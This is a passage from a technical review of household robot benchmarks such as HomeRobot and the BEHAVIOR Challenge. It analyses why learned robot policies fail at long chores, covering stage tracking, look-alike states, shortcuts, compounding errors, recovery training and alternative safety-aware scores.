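In simulation, when the robot was given true object labels, the main obstacle was placing the object, which succeeded in fewer than a third of the episodes that reached that stage. With an object detector instead, the robot usually failed at the first stage. The learned skills were trained on true labels, which did not contain the detector's mistakes. Hand-written rules did better, finding the object in 28.7% of episodes, because they combined many uncertain detections in a map.

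In 20 attempts in the real apartment, the learned skills found the object 14 times, picked it up nine times, found the destination six times and finished four times. About a third of the remaining attempts failed at each stage. This is consistent with a roughly constant risk, but 20 attempts are far too few to rule out compounding or to show that learned skills beat hand-written rules, which finished three times. Yenamandra and colleagues combined familiar and new categories in these results, so we can't tell how much the unfamiliar objects contributed.

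Later results on the same benchmark also point to problems at hand-offs. According to *MoTo* (2025), a conventional navigation method improved success at finding the destination by 6.65% but overall success by only 0.48%, because it brought the robot near the furniture without checking that the arm could work from there. Choosing the parking position with the next action in mind raised overall success by 3.52%. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a household robot system that succeeded in 71.7% of trials. Its success rate fell to 60.0% without the step that aligns the base before grasping, and to 55.0% without its procedures for recovering from mistakes.

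Real robots can now succeed much more than 20% of the time on some similar tasks. In *Affordance RAG* (2025), a Stretch robot moved everyday objects successfully in 85% of 40 trials. Without the step that accounts for how well the robot can grasp or place each candidate, success fell to 70%, although the system retrieved the right objects just as often. The rooms and rules differ from HomeRobot's, so the gap between 20% and 85% does not measure progress.

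The VLAs tested in *PAIR* (2026) still cannot complete longer chores. The robots were given household requests collected from survey participants, which need 9.9 subtasks on average, including pressing buttons on realistic appliances. Human operators completed every task in the training episodes, but six VLA variants completed none of the 120 test episodes. Placing an object succeeded only 1.2% of the time, mostly because the robot had already failed to pick the object up or to open the appliance door. The BEHAVIOR section on small deviations covers what happens between VLA skills when the earlier steps do succeed.

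## BEHAVIOR: robots that lose their place in a chore

In Habitat's skill chains, a planning program stored the order of the steps and selected the next one for the robot. In BEHAVIOR, the learned policy usually has to infer from camera images how much of the chore is done. When it gets this wrong, the robot may stop early, do the steps in the wrong order or carry out part of a different chore.

When a robot appears to have lost its goal during a chore, it may have switched goals (drift), be unable to tell two stages apart (aliasing), or be treating something like the room it starts in as a sign of which chore to do (a shortcut).

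### Two years of the challenge

Between 2025 and 2026, the BEHAVIOR Challenge grew from 50 tasks in three simulated scenes to 100 tasks in seven, with a tighter time limit. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye et al., 2026) compares the two editions and describes the system that came second in 2026. Each task comes with 200 human demonstrations, which average 5.9 minutes for the 2026 tasks, slightly less than in 2025.

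Teams test their own policies on ten public versions of each task. The organisers then rerun the top entries on hidden versions, and the scores from those runs decide the final ranking, according to the rules the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) published in October. In the table, the Robot Learning Collective is the team of Larchenko and colleagues, and IF1001 is the team of He and colleagues.

| Team | Year and place | Q-score, hidden test | Full-task success, hidden test |
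|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 2025, 1st | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| The North Star | 2025, 4th | 0.120 | 7.6% |
| The North Star | 2026, 1st | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001 | 2026, 2nd | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber | 2026, 3rd | 0.596 | 39.6% |

Little of this rise comes from the new tasks being easier. On the public versions, the runner-up's system scored 0.588 on the 50 tasks from 2025 and 0.639 on the 50 new ones. Its score on the old tasks was more than double the old winning score, even though it had less time to do them.

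Robots also get further before they fail. In episodes without full success, the 2025 winner met about 16% of the goal conditions on average, and the 2026 winner met about 39%. These averages are calculated from the two columns, since a full success counts as 1 in the Q-score.

The hidden test matters because public scores can be misleading. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that a system called A²-MEAS achieved a Q-score of 0.641 and 45.4% full success on the public versions. The entry of that name scored 0.498 and 32.0% on the hidden ones. The gap could come from choosing models by their public scores, although the report may also describe a later version of the system. The runner-up scored almost the same on both, with 0.613 on the public versions and 0.615 on the hidden ones.

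### Two moments that look the same

In one of the 2025 tasks, the robot picks up a radio, switches it on and puts it back. When the radio is just above the table, the cameras show almost the same picture whether the robot is lifting it or putting it down. In another task, the robot makes popcorn and faces a closed microwave twice. The first time it has to open the door, and the second time, with the popcorn inside, it has to press the button.

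Larchenko and colleagues found that their model, when given only the current images, confused moments that look alike, a problem called state aliasing. A robot that mistakes lifting a radio for putting it back will return the radio to the table without switching it on. It will seem to have given up, although its task code hasn't changed.

A short memory doesn't solve the problem. The runner-up's policy in 2026 received three images covering the last two seconds, but a robot may have been holding a radio motionless for longer than that.

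### Keeping track of the stage

The 2025 winners' remedy was to give the policy a number for the current stage of the chore. They first cut every demonstration into slices of equal length, between 5 and 15 depending on the task, and numbered the slices. During an episode, the tracker repeats three steps each time the policy takes in new images:

1. It predicts the stage. A simple classifier reads the network's summary of the current images and the task code, and picks the most likely stage for that task.
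2. It takes a vote among the last three predictions. If at least two of them name the next stage, the tracker moves forward by one. If all three name the stage two ahead, it also moves forward by one. If all three name the previous stage, it moves back by one. After any move, it discards the old predictions and starts collecting new ones.
3. It feeds the result back. The network combines the stage number with the task code and uses both when it chooses the next actions.

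In one recorded radio episode, the robot was picking up the radio in stage 2 when some of the classifier's predictions jumped to stage 9, where the robot puts the radio back. The tracker stayed at stage 2 because only votes for stages close to the current one count under its rules.

The classifier receives the same ambiguous images as the rest of the policy, so it can't reliably distinguish lifting from putting back either. Larchenko and colleagues report that it was about 99% accurate, but that was on the training data, where it may have memorised details of individual demonstrations. The system resolves the ambiguity with the stored number, a small integer that can only change by one at a time and is in effect its only long-term memory.

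This makes mistakes persist. If the tracker moves forward too early, it needs three unanimous votes to go back, and those votes come from the same classifier that made the mistake. For the radio task, the team added a rule that moved the tracker back two stages if it reached the last one while the radio was still off. The version that He and colleagues used in 2026 can't move back from the last stage.

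Larchenko and colleagues ran no controlled comparison with and without the tracker, so their win doesn't show how much it helped.

### Why equal slices fitted badly

For their 2026 entry, Larchenko and colleagues checked the time slices against annotations that mark which step the demonstrator was performing in each frame. The slices matched the steps badly:

- On average, only half of the frames in a slice belonged to its most common step.
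- In 57% of the 1,093 slices, no single step covered more than half of the frames.
- The borders between slices were no closer to the real borders between steps than random borders would have been.

Demonstrators work at different speeds, and some do the steps in a different order. If one takes an extra 20 seconds to pick up a book, every later step shifts relative to the slices. The 2025 classifier had therefore learned to estimate roughly what fraction of the episode had passed, which doesn't reliably indicate whether the robot has already switched on the radio.

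The team replaced the slices with 413 stages based on the annotated steps, between two and nine per task. They ended each demonstration where the task was complete and matched its steps to the typical sequence for that task, counting retries as part of the current step. They then set the stage boundaries where the demonstrations agreed. Where people worked in different orders, as when sorting vegetables, the stages record progress without fixing an order. Similar-looking states of the same appliance always go in separate stages, which addresses cases like the microwave.

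The team also made the vote more cautious. It now covers four seconds of predictions, and a stage has to last at least two-thirds as long as it did in the fastest demonstration.

This is a better description of a chore, but the 2026 results don't show that it makes a large difference. The team's learned policy scored 0.392 on the public versions. The runner-up still used 1,120 equal time slices and scored 0.613. The two systems differ in many other ways, including the pretrained model they started from, and those differences evidently mattered more.

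### How much the stage number matters

He and colleagues compared their tracker with a simple clock that used no camera input and moved through the stages at a constant rate, finishing the last one when the time limit ran out. The system scored 0.494 with predicted stages, with a full success rate of 26.9%, and 0.480 with the clock, with a full success rate of 25.2%.

This difference is too small to show whether predicting stages helps, because it is no larger than the spread between identical runs. When the team later ran its final system three times on the same 1,000 episodes, the scores were 0.605, 0.617 and 0.619.

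The clock also hurt performance surprisingly little, given how inaccurate it was. The time limit is 1.5 times the average human duration, so a robot working at an average human pace would finish the chore when the clock was only two-thirds of the way through the stages. Perhaps the stage number matters in a few chores with look-alike moments and makes no difference in the rest. Or the policy may have learned to rely mostly on the images, in which case even a perfect tracker would not help much. Results for individual tasks, such as the radio task, would help distinguish these possibilities.

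In a second experiment, He and colleagues changed only the stage number. They took 2,000 moments from demonstrations of assembling gift baskets, kept the images and random noise fixed, and gave the policy each possible stage number in turn. They then measured how far its predicted actions were from the demonstrator's. The effect of a wrong number varied between stages and was especially large in the last one, so the policy uses the stage number in at least part of this chore. This is good evidence that the stage number carries information the images lack, although the experiment measured predicted actions, not completed baskets.

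The team also tried recognising the current step, such as "pick up the cookie", and looking up the stage in which that step usually occurs. They used this on 24 tasks in which each step tends to fall in one particular stage. The Q-score rose from 0.681 to 0.707, and the full success rate from 52.5% to 56.3%. With 240 episodes in each condition, that is about nine more completed chores, which could easily be due to chance.

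### Stopping early and skipping ahead

Larchenko and colleagues' failure reviews label an error "order" when the robot does steps in the wrong sequence or decides too early that it has finished. They traced a substantial share of the 2025 order errors to the ends of the demonstrations. The people steering the robot often carried on after the task was complete, so the training data included leftover frames in which the robot often did very little.

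The official test ends an episode as soon as every goal condition holds, so a robot in the test never has to act after finishing a chore. But the policy had learned from the leftover frames to do very little in a scene that looks finished, and a kitchen with one plate still to put away can look very much like a finished kitchen.

For 2026, the team cut every demonstration at the moment of success. On ten tasks reviewed in both years, with ten episodes per task, order errors fell from 13.0 to 6.7 episodes. When an episode had several causes, the team divided it equally among them. Full success on these tasks rose from 20% to 36%, so there were fewer failures overall, but order errors fell faster than the rest, from about 16% of failures to about 10%.

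I would call this aliasing rather than drift. The robot stopped early because it couldn't tell a nearly finished chore from a finished one, not because it had taken up another goal. The demonstrations contained different actions for the two cases. Once the robot stopped, the image stayed the same, so there was little to make it start again. Action copying could have made this worse.

The evidence that cutting the tails caused the improvement is only moderate. The 2026 policy also had better stages, more training and demonstrations of 50 more tasks, and the team did not isolate the effect of any of these changes. The people who built the policy assigned the labels, and the Robot Learning Collective warns on its project page that this labelling is subjective.

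Some order errors remained after all these changes. In one task, the robot has to position a storage box and then fill it with books, but the 2026 policy sometimes tried to pick up the books first. Larchenko and colleagues found that the stage number was correct in these cases, so the policy was receiving the information it needed but not acting on it.

This rules out the usual form of aliasing, where the two stages have identical inputs. It seems more likely that the policy learned a shortcut. In most training frames, the images alone are enough to predict the next action, so using the stage number does little to reduce the training error. If the demonstrations nearly always show a robot reaching for books when it is standing in front of them, the image of the books may affect the policy's action more than the stage number does. Researchers could test this by changing the stage number while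 the robot faces the books, as He and colleagues did with the gift baskets. If the actions hardly changed, the policy would be ignoring the number at that point. If they changed a lot, something else would have to explain why the robot loses its place.

### A chicken on the shoe rack

The video review by Rasouli and colleagues covers all 50 of the 2025 tasks. Failed grasps were the most common problem. When the reviewers counted every occurrence, errors in the order of steps were more common than collisions and almost as common as failures to put an object in the right place.

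Task confusion produced stranger errors. Besides the chicken on the shoe rack, the reviewers saw a robot carry a shoe to the kitchen and put it in the fridge.

The 2025 tasks included putting shoes on a rack and clearing food from a table into a fridge. Each mix-up therefore combines an object from one kind of chore with the destination from another. A shortcut triggered by the sight of the rack could explain the mix-up with the chicken.

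The shoe is harder to explain this way, because the robot first had to take it to the kitchen. It headed for the wrong place while its navigation and grip were working normally. Among the published BEHAVIOR failures, this comes closest to goal drift. Even so, something the robot saw along the way may have triggered the error. For example, a corridor seen over a full gripper may look much the same in both chores, in which case the cause would again be aliasing or a shortcut.

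If the robot then went back for food and started clearing the table, it had taken up the other chore, but if it returned to the remaining shoes, it had only put one shoe in the wrong place. Rasouli and colleagues don't describe what it did next, and they didn't rerun the episode with the fridge out of sight.

Larchenko and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that, in rare cases, their robot drove to a location that belonged to a different task. For certain tasks, the policy trained on all 50 tasks also did worse than one trained on fewer. They suggest this was either because short tasks made up little of the training data or because the policy confused tasks that look alike.

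### Seventeen chores in one kitchen

Many tasks look alike at the start. He and colleagues found that 17 of the 100 tasks in 2026 begin in the same kitchen. A policy that infers the chore from the room will often be right when only one task starts in that room, but in this kitchen it has 17 chores to choose from.

The team therefore separated tasks that start in the same room. They drew a graph linking any two tasks that share a scene and a starting room, then divided the tasks into groups with no linked pairs. The 17 kitchen tasks are all linked to one another, so at least 17 groups were necessary, and 17 were enough, with five or six tasks in each.

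For each group, the team trained an adapter, a comparatively small set of extra weights that adjusts a network without changing its original weights. At the start of an episode, the system uses the task code to pick the right adapter. The Q-score rose from 0.434 to 0.494, and full success rose from 21.3% to 26.9%. With 1,000 episodes in each condition, these gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

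The adapters make a shortcut from room to task harmless without removing it, because within each group the starting room identifies the chore. One would expect this kind of improvement if the shared policy had been mixing up chores that start in the same room.

But a simpler explanation is the extra training and data. Each adapter received 40,000 more training steps on only a few tasks, and the team added recordings of successful runs from *Openpi Comet* (2025), the runner-up's project in the 2025 challenge. Extra training on fewer tasks tends to help anyway. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports that one shared model scored 0.452 on 50 of the 2026 tasks, while policies specialised by task scored 0.576. Larchenko and colleagues noticed in 2025 that fine-tuning on one or two tasks gave a large boost early in training, but that the shared model later reached a similar level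 without it. This suggests that specialising partly makes up for too little training.

The results for the separate groups don't show which explanation is right. Fourteen groups improved and three got worse, one of which fell from 0.362 to 0.276. Each group contains exactly one of the 17 kitchen tasks, so comparing groups can't show whether those tasks improved the most. A better control would be to train 17 adapters in the same way on randomly chosen groups. If these did just as well, confusion between rooms would explain little of the gain.

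An even more direct test would be to start a kitchen chore in a different room. A policy that infers its task from the room should then begin a chore that belongs to the new room. The official test can't detect this shortcut because its episodes start in much the same situations as the demonstrations.

### Able but unreliable

A robot that fails a chore may be unable to do it, or it may be able to but still fail most of the time. Results from He and colleagues help separate these cases. For each public version of each task, they took the best result from all their evaluations, which used different settings. These best results have a Q-score of 0.891 and a full success rate of 79.5%, compared with 0.613 and 40.9% for the final system, run once per version.

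The challenge forbids teams from submitting results assembled this way, and He and colleagues present theirs as an optimistic upper bound. But the result shows that some version of their system completed nearly four-fifths of the episodes at least once, so the system was capable of the skills those episodes required.

Retrying alone produces a big improvement, though. If every episode had the same chance p of success and all attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

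$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With p = 0.409 and k = 3, this gives 0.79. Three random draws would therefore be enough to reach the runner-up's figure, and the team ran many more than three evaluations. The best results still stop at 79.5%, so failures must be concentrated in certain episodes, with some episodes nearly always succeeding and others nearly always failing.

In three rounds of ten episodes, the final system stored the honey every time but never cleaned the trumpet or made a pizza. It never finished picking up the toys either, but it met between 42% and 50% of the goal conditions in each round. It brought water successfully in 50% of episodes in the first round and 90% in the other two.

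Repeated failure on tasks like cleaning the trumpet suggests a missing skill or a consistently wrong cue, since trying again fixes neither. Aliasing is more likely to show up in tasks with mixed results, because a policy that can't tell two stages apart and picks one of two actions at random will complete the chore only on some attempts. But an awkward grasp that works half the time produces the same pattern, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether the robot is losing its place or dropping things.

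*Openpi Comet* reported a similar gap a year earlier. Its improved system had a Q-score of 0.345 and 15% full success, compared with 0.611 and 35% for the best results from all its saved versions. Single-run scores have risen a lot since then, but there is still a wide gap between what these systems can do once and what they do regularly.

### What the Q-score leaves out

The Q-score is based only on the end of an episode, so it misses some cases of robots losing their place. A robot that puts a book in a box, loses track of the stage and takes the book out again gets the same score as one that never touched the book. Counting how often a goal condition becomes true and later false would be a simple way to measure this behavior. Some teams already have the data. For example, Larchenko and colleagues logged goal progress throughout their 2026 episodes.

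The BEHAVIOR Challenge ranks teams by partial credit because, according to its organisers, this gives a smoother and more reliable comparison than full success alone. This was useful in 2025, when even the winner completed only one chore in eight. In 2026, ranking by full success would have left the top six teams in the same order.

Rasouli and colleagues object mainly on grounds of safety, and they propose two alternative scores. The first, sQ, gives credit for a goal condition only if the robot also treated the object properly:

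$$sQ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \, p_i \, h_i$$

Here g is 1 if the condition holds at the end, as in the ordinary Q-score. The placement term p is 0 if an object that should stand upright, such as a kettle, is tilted by more than 30°. The handling term h is 0 if the robot dropped or mishandled something fragile, electrical, full or cooked. In the chore with three kitchen appliances and a cabinet door, a robot might put all three appliances away but drop one on the way and leave the door ajar. It would have a Q-score of 0.75 and an sQ of 0.50.

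The second score, seQ, adds M further conditions for objects that the robot uses but isn't asked to move, such as a chopping board:

$$seQ = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \, p_i \, h_i + \sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j}{N + M}$$

The term s is 0 if the robot knocks such an object down or moves it more than 10 cm. For example, a robot packing a lunch box scores 5 out of 8, or 0.625, if it meets four of the six goal conditions and leaves the box in place but drops the chopping board.

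Rasouli and colleagues reran the top two 2025 policies on 20 tasks of moderate difficulty:

| Policy | Q | sQ | seQ | seQ if no support object had been disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 0.256 | 0.239 | 0.356 | 0.395 |
| 2025 runner-up | 0.192 | 0.173 | 0.304 | 0.338 |

The drop from Q to sQ is small even though the winner mishandled at least one target object in 17 of the 20 tasks. In many cases the robot then failed the goal condition too, so there was no credit to deduct. Robots that fail early also have few chances to break anything. The better policies of 2026 get further into each chore, so the penalty could be larger for them.

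The seQ score is also flawed because it gives credit for untouched objects, such as a chopping board, which makes it higher than Q for both policies. In the cabbage-cooking task, the winner met none of the goal conditions and disturbed an average of 1.5 support objects per episode, yet had a seQ of 0.389. A robot that stood still would have scored 0.556. It therefore makes sense to compare seQ only with the last column, which shows what the same policy would have scored if it had left the support objects alone.

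Both scores also cover only the objects in the task's definition, so a robot could knock over a lamp in the next room without lowering either score. *OopsieVerse* (2026) gives the simulator a general model of damage. It works in the simulators OmniGibson and RoboCasa, and can warn people steering the robot while they record demonstrations. If the warnings lead to more careful demonstrations, policies trained on them may be more careful too.

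## BEHAVIOR: small deviations that end a task

A robot can reach for the right object at the right step of a chore and still fail because its gripper closes slightly to one side. Clumsy picking and placing is the largest category in the failure reviews by Larchenko and colleagues. On the ten tasks they reviewed in both years, it accounted for 29.8 of 80 failed episodes in 2025 and 32.2 of 64 in 2026. They suggest that its share grew because robots now get past the early steps and reach more of the difficult ones.

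A missed grasp would cost only a few seconds if the robot tried again. In 2025 it often didn't.

### A gripper closed on air

When the 2025 winner's gripper missed an object, it tended to stay closed. The demonstrations almost never show a gripper reopening after a miss, so the policy had few examples of how to recover.

The recording procedure explains this gap. Steering a two-armed robot by remote control is hard, and the human operators made mistakes too. But they recorded each task in steps and restarted any step that failed, so the finished recordings show only successes. Larchenko and colleagues found that small departures from these idealized paths often made the policy freeze or move at random. Unlike the test episodes, the recordings also unintentionally favor easier versions of each task.

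The team added a simple rule outside the network. If a gripper is closed at a stage where it was never closed in that task's demonstrations, the rule treats it as a failed grasp and opens the gripper. The rule roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where missed grasps were common. In a separate check on 13 tasks, with three episodes each, it multiplied the Q-score by 2.2.

Although 39 episodes is a small sample, the result is informative because the rule does so little. It only returns the gripper to a position the policy can handle. It doesn't move the arm or find the object, and the policy still has to make the grasp itself. In many of these episodes, the robot therefore had the necessary skill and lacked only a way to recover from its first mistake. This is good evidence of compounding error, since undoing one consequence of the miss prevented many of the failures.

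A closed gripper isn't always a mistake, because the robot also presses buttons with it. For 2026, Larchenko and colleagues changed the rule to leave a gripper fully closed only at stages where operators kept it closed for at least half a second in more than 15% of the demonstrations. They also kept grasping and pressing in separate stages so that the rule could distinguish a missed grasp from a press.

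Another change in 2026 kept the robot's posture closer to the demonstrations. The operators' controls move the four torso joints only in certain combinations, which two numbers can describe. The new policy outputs those two numbers instead of four joint positions, so it can only command torso postures that the operators' controls could produce. On the ten reviewed tasks, the number of episodes with falls dropped from 7.2 to 4.5. This change is a plausible reason, but the team also changed many other things.

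### Starting in the middle of a chore

A robot that fails early in an episode never attempts the later steps, so complete episodes are a poor way to study individual steps. Two benchmarks from 2026 solve this by restoring the simulator to the moment before a demonstrated step and testing only that step.

Wei, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ManiUnit*, chose 20 such moments for each of 21 skills, such as picking up, pouring and closing a drawer. They prepared three versions of each moment, for a total of 1,260 test instances: the demonstrated state, one with the robot's base moved, and one with some arm or torso joints changed. All three versions have the same instruction and success condition, and they rejected any change that caused a collision or made the robot lose its grip.

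The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over skills. StarVLA-PI and StarVLA-GR00T are two VLAs from an open-source project, and π0.5 is the pretrained VLA that the 2025 winner was based on. Wei and colleagues tested π0.5 only on a smaller set.

| Policy and test set | Demonstrated start | Base moved | Joints changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarVLA-PI, 21 skills | 60.1 | 51.2 | 26.5 |
| StarVLA-GR00T, 21 skills | 63.5 | 51.3 | 28.2 |
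| StarVLA-GR00T, 7 skills | 77.8 | 64.0 | 29.6 |
| π0.5, 7 skills | 80.0 | 65.8 | 53.0 |

The base moved by about 10 cm, and a robot could easily misjudge where to park by that much. The joint changes were much larger. In the median case, the joint that moved most turned by 0.916 radians, or about 52°. The right-hand column therefore shows that the policies depend heavily on starting in roughly the demonstrated posture, not that a slight change of posture halves success.

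StarVLA-PI failed in about 40% of the trials that began from demonstrated starts. Those starts come from the policies' training data, so an unfamiliar starting position can't explain the failures. The policy either lacked the skill or made errors that grew within the step, which lasts 18 seconds on average.

Some skills were far more sensitive than others. StarVLA-PI released objects successfully in every trial from the demonstrated start and in 86.7% of trials with changed joints. Its success rate at lighting a fire fell from 100% to 78.3% when the base moved and to 8.3% when the joints changed.

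π0.5 coped with the joint changes better than the other policies. Wei and colleagues point out that it had already learned to control many kinds of robot, whereas the parts of the StarVLA policies that produce actions started from random weights. They suggest that demonstrations with more varied starting positions would help.

### Moving the object instead of the robot

Wei and colleagues also ran object-shift tests on picking up objects. They left the robot where it was and moved the target, changed its colour or put another object nearby. They ran 35 trials per condition for each of four policies, in seven scenes.

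Moving the target lowered success the most, from 91.4% to 74.3% for the best policy and from 71.4% to 20.0% for the most affected one. New colours and distractors lowered success by at most 11.4 points, or four trials out of 35.

These policies evidently don't depend much on colour. Their dependence on position could be a shortcut if the hand still goes to where the object stood in the demonstrations. But they may instead fail because the new position requires an arm movement they never learned. Researchers would have to record where the hand went in the failed trials to tell these explanations apart.

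### Posture as a clue to the current step

Another experiment suggests that the robot is sensitive to posture partly because it loses track of which step it is on. For two tasks, turning on a radio and picking up trash, Wei and colleagues trained two policies from the same π0.5 weights. One learned from complete demonstrations and received only the task instruction, while the other learned from separate steps and received an instruction naming the step.

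When the joints changed, success on single steps fell from 60.0% to 32.0% for the first policy, but only from 84.0% to 76.0% for the second. The first policy has to infer the current step, and the position of the arms is one clue, so an unusual posture may have led it to attempt the wrong step. The second policy was given the current step in an instruction. But it had also trained only on manipulation, which may have made it more robust in general, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction.

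Wei and colleagues then combined the two policies using a planner that chose when to switch to the second and which step to name. Full-task success rose from 4% to 18% over 100 episodes.

### Which steps fail

In *Behavior-Skill*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested models on every step of 500 demonstrations held out of training. π0.5 completed 48.4% of the steps when the instruction named the step and 42.4% when it named only the task. GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, completed 42.5% and 36.9%, respectively.

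Both models struggled to open and close lids, close doors, pick up objects and pour. They were much more reliable at driving to a place, holding, releasing, spraying and sweeping. Most of the difficult steps require precise contact with an object, so small errors in hand position matter more.

The same skill can vary widely in difficulty from task to task. In a closer study of 12 tasks, a policy that received only task instructions opened the door in 9.0% of attempts when making popcorn and 78.0% when cooking hot dogs. Its success rate at putting one object inside another ranged from 15.2% for shoes to 88.0% for hot dogs.

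Ma and colleagues contrast these results with complete episodes. When making popcorn, one policy completed 75.0% of the steps from restored states, but its Q-score in complete episodes was only 10.0%. This looks like compounding error, but the popcorn task has eight steps, and

$$0.75^8 \approx 0.10$$

Independent failures at a constant rate would therefore be enough to produce the low score. The gap is wider for washing a baseball cap, where the policy completed 80.0% of the steps separately but had a Q-score of zero.

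### The same skills alone and in sequence

A clearer sign of compounding would be a skill that does worse after other skills than alone. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, made this comparison with π0.5-based policies specialised in navigating, grasping, placing, operating switches and handling doors.

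These skills succeeded in 90 of 104 trials when started from restored states, including 28 of 29 grasps, all seven door openings and 27 of 35 navigations. Rui and colleagues then had a software agent call the same skills in sequence, each starting wherever the last had ended. Every 200 simulator steps, a vision-language model judged from the camera images whether the current skill was complete. The agent could retry a skill or change the plan. It attempted each of ten tasks once and completed only the radio task.

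The success rate of one in ten partly reflects the length of the tasks, which need between four and 26 skills. If every skill succeeded 86.5% of the time, independently and without retries, the robot would complete about two tasks in ten. The two tests also measured success differently. A model judged the separate skills, with human review, while the simulator checked whether complete tasks met their goal conditions.

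The robot's progress through each task is better evidence. At the same constant rate, it would complete about 45% of the steps on average before its first failure. Over three runs of each task, it completed only 19.5%, even though it could retry. This suggests that the skills did perform worse in sequence, as Shukla and colleagues found for the second pick from a fridge in Habitat's tasks. The estimate is rough because Rui and colleagues had few trials of most skills and one person scored the progress from video.

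They sorted 130 failed attempts from one run of each task:

| What went wrong | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The target was out of view, or the robot chose the wrong one | 37 |
| The robot stopped too far away to reach the target | 35 |
| The grasp did not close or hold | 31 |
| The robot reached a handle, switch or button but did not operate it | 15 |
| The robot put the object in the wrong position | 12 |

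The second row, which covers only about a quarter of the failures, is the starting-state mismatch also seen in Habitat's skill chains. The labels come from the vision-language model's explanations. Two people confirmed that 20 of 21 audited failures were real, but they did not check the causes.

Rui and colleagues tested the effect of parking position by comparing two rules for ending a navigation step. The looser rule only required the robot to reach the right area, while the stricter one also required the target to be within arm's reach. The stricter rule led to 25 more navigation attempts and allowed the radio task to succeed, but the other nine tasks still failed.

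### The bacon on the lower shelf

In all 199 training demonstrations of the bacon-cooking task, the tray of bacon was at about the same height in the fridge. In seven of the ten public test episodes in 2026, it was on a shelf about 41 cm lower. Larchenko and colleagues report that their Q-score on this task fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero. Of the 50 tasks used in both years, this was the only one on which they did significantly worse.

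The other three episodes also scored zero, even though the tray was not on the lower shelf in those. So the obvious explanation, a shortcut in which the policy learned to reach for a certain height instead of for the tray, may not account for all the failures.

If the new policy had been as good at this task as the old one, three zeros would have been surprising. An average of 0.757 means that at most 24.3% of the old policy's episodes can have scored zero. The chance of three zeros in a row would then be at most

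$$0.243^3 \approx 0.014$$

So something else had probably gone wrong with the task, and it could have caused the other seven failures too. Larchenko and colleagues say only that the shelf "likely contributed".

Another team's result shows that the lower shelf didn't make the task hopeless. A²-MEAS, the system described in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, had a Q-score of 0.614 on the public bacon episodes. Even if it got full marks in the three episodes with the higher tray, it must have averaged at least about 0.45 in the other seven.

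Researchers could measure how much the shelf matters by running the 2026 policy on all ten episodes twice, once with the tray on each shelf. If the robot reached for the upper shelf when the tray was on the lower one, the policy would have learned a shortcut. If the robot turned towards the tray but couldn't get its arm low enough, it would lack a skill that the demonstrations never taught.

### Teaching a robot to recover

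The direct remedy for training data that lacks recoveries is to add some. Larchenko and colleagues tried this in several ways for 2026, each time restoring the simulator to a state where their policy had failed. In this respect, their method resembles DAgger.

They first had coding agents write scripts to recover from particular failures, with steps such as approaching, grasping and handing control back to the policy. Training on the scripted recoveries raised success at turning on the radio from about 50% to 60–75%. For hanging pictures, it fixed the targeted failure but not the whole task. Writing and checking scripts for 100 tasks would have taken too long.

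Next, people took over the robot by remote control and recorded 70 corrections, about nine minutes in total, for a task in which it sets up a coffee station. The team then trained one copy of the policy further on only the original 200 demonstrations, and another with 5% of its training samples drawn from the corrections. The Q-score was 0.267 without corrections and 0.367 with them. With a p-value of 0.131, chance alone would produce a gain at least this large about 13% of the time. This is weak evidence that corrections help, but the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial benefit.

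Much stronger evidence comes from a real robot that makes pour-over coffee. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes tests of two steps just after the robot had failed to grasp the filter. When the policy tried again, it completed the steps in 14 and 8 of 100 trials. The researchers added a small network, trained on corrections, that receives a record of the failed attempt and adjusts the policy's movements. With this network, the robot succeeded in 94 and 82 of 100 trials.

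This also shows that retrying has limits. The gripper rule worked because the 2025 policy could often make the grasp on another attempt. The coffee trials all began after a failure, so they may overrepresent positions that the policy repeatedly gets wrong. In those trials, the robot needed to do something different. The added network was trained for these failures, so the result doesn't show that it would help with others.

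### Recovery that nobody taught

Policies can learn to recover from some mistakes without any recovery data. In 2025, Larchenko and colleagues found that policies trained on a single task never tried to recover, while the same design trained on all 50 tasks sometimes picked up fallen objects or reopened an empty gripper. Reopening was too rare to raise the success rate much. The 2026 policy, trained on 100 tasks, recovers more often and with less hesitation. In one episode, it dropped a beetroot, picked it up and carried on. In another, it put a trash bin down too early, then dropped a can straight in without the usual step of picking the bin up again.

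A likely reason is that one task's mistake can look like another task's starting point. A vegetable on the floor during a cooking task, for example, resembles the start of a tidying task. The same overlap may have led a robot to put a shoe in the fridge. Larchenko and colleagues give examples of recovery but no counts. The 2026 policy had also trained for longer, so the number of tasks may not be the only cause.

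The learned policy in A²-MEAS behaved similarly. It retrieved a dropped boxing glove and finished washing it, although no demonstration of that task included such a drop. In two other episodes, the robot recovered an ear of corn and adjusted its grip on a bottle, but needed so many attempts that it ran out of time.

Other mistakes can't be corrected. In the same tests, a garden cart tipped over and the robot couldn't right it, a lamp fell into a gap between pieces of furniture, and chopped food scattered into a sink. DAgger's theoretical advantage disappears in such cases, and the robot has to avoid the mistake.

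### Short interventions by a language model

A general-purpose language model might be able to recover from a failure that is not in the demonstrations. In Larchenko and colleagues' first system based on this idea, the learned policy controlled the robot while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol monitored the three cameras at one frame per second. If the robot fell or kept failing the same grasp, Sol wrote instructions for a recovery and GPT-6 Astra took over. Astra could intervene up to three times per episode, for at most 30 seconds each time.

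The team could not attribute any gain to these interventions. On one task, two monitored runs had a Q-score of 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the policy alone, but in one of those runs Astra never acted. The monitored system also scored zero in all eight episodes of two tasks that involve attaching parts. After each recovery, control went back to a policy that couldn't make the precise final movement.

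Astra could perform the recoveries when tested on them separately. The team turned failures into exercises of 15 to 30 seconds with a goal that the simulator could check, such as grasping one object. Astra solved every exercise the team tried, over several rounds of acting and looking. These solutions could be used as recovery demonstrations, but the team ran out of time to train on them.

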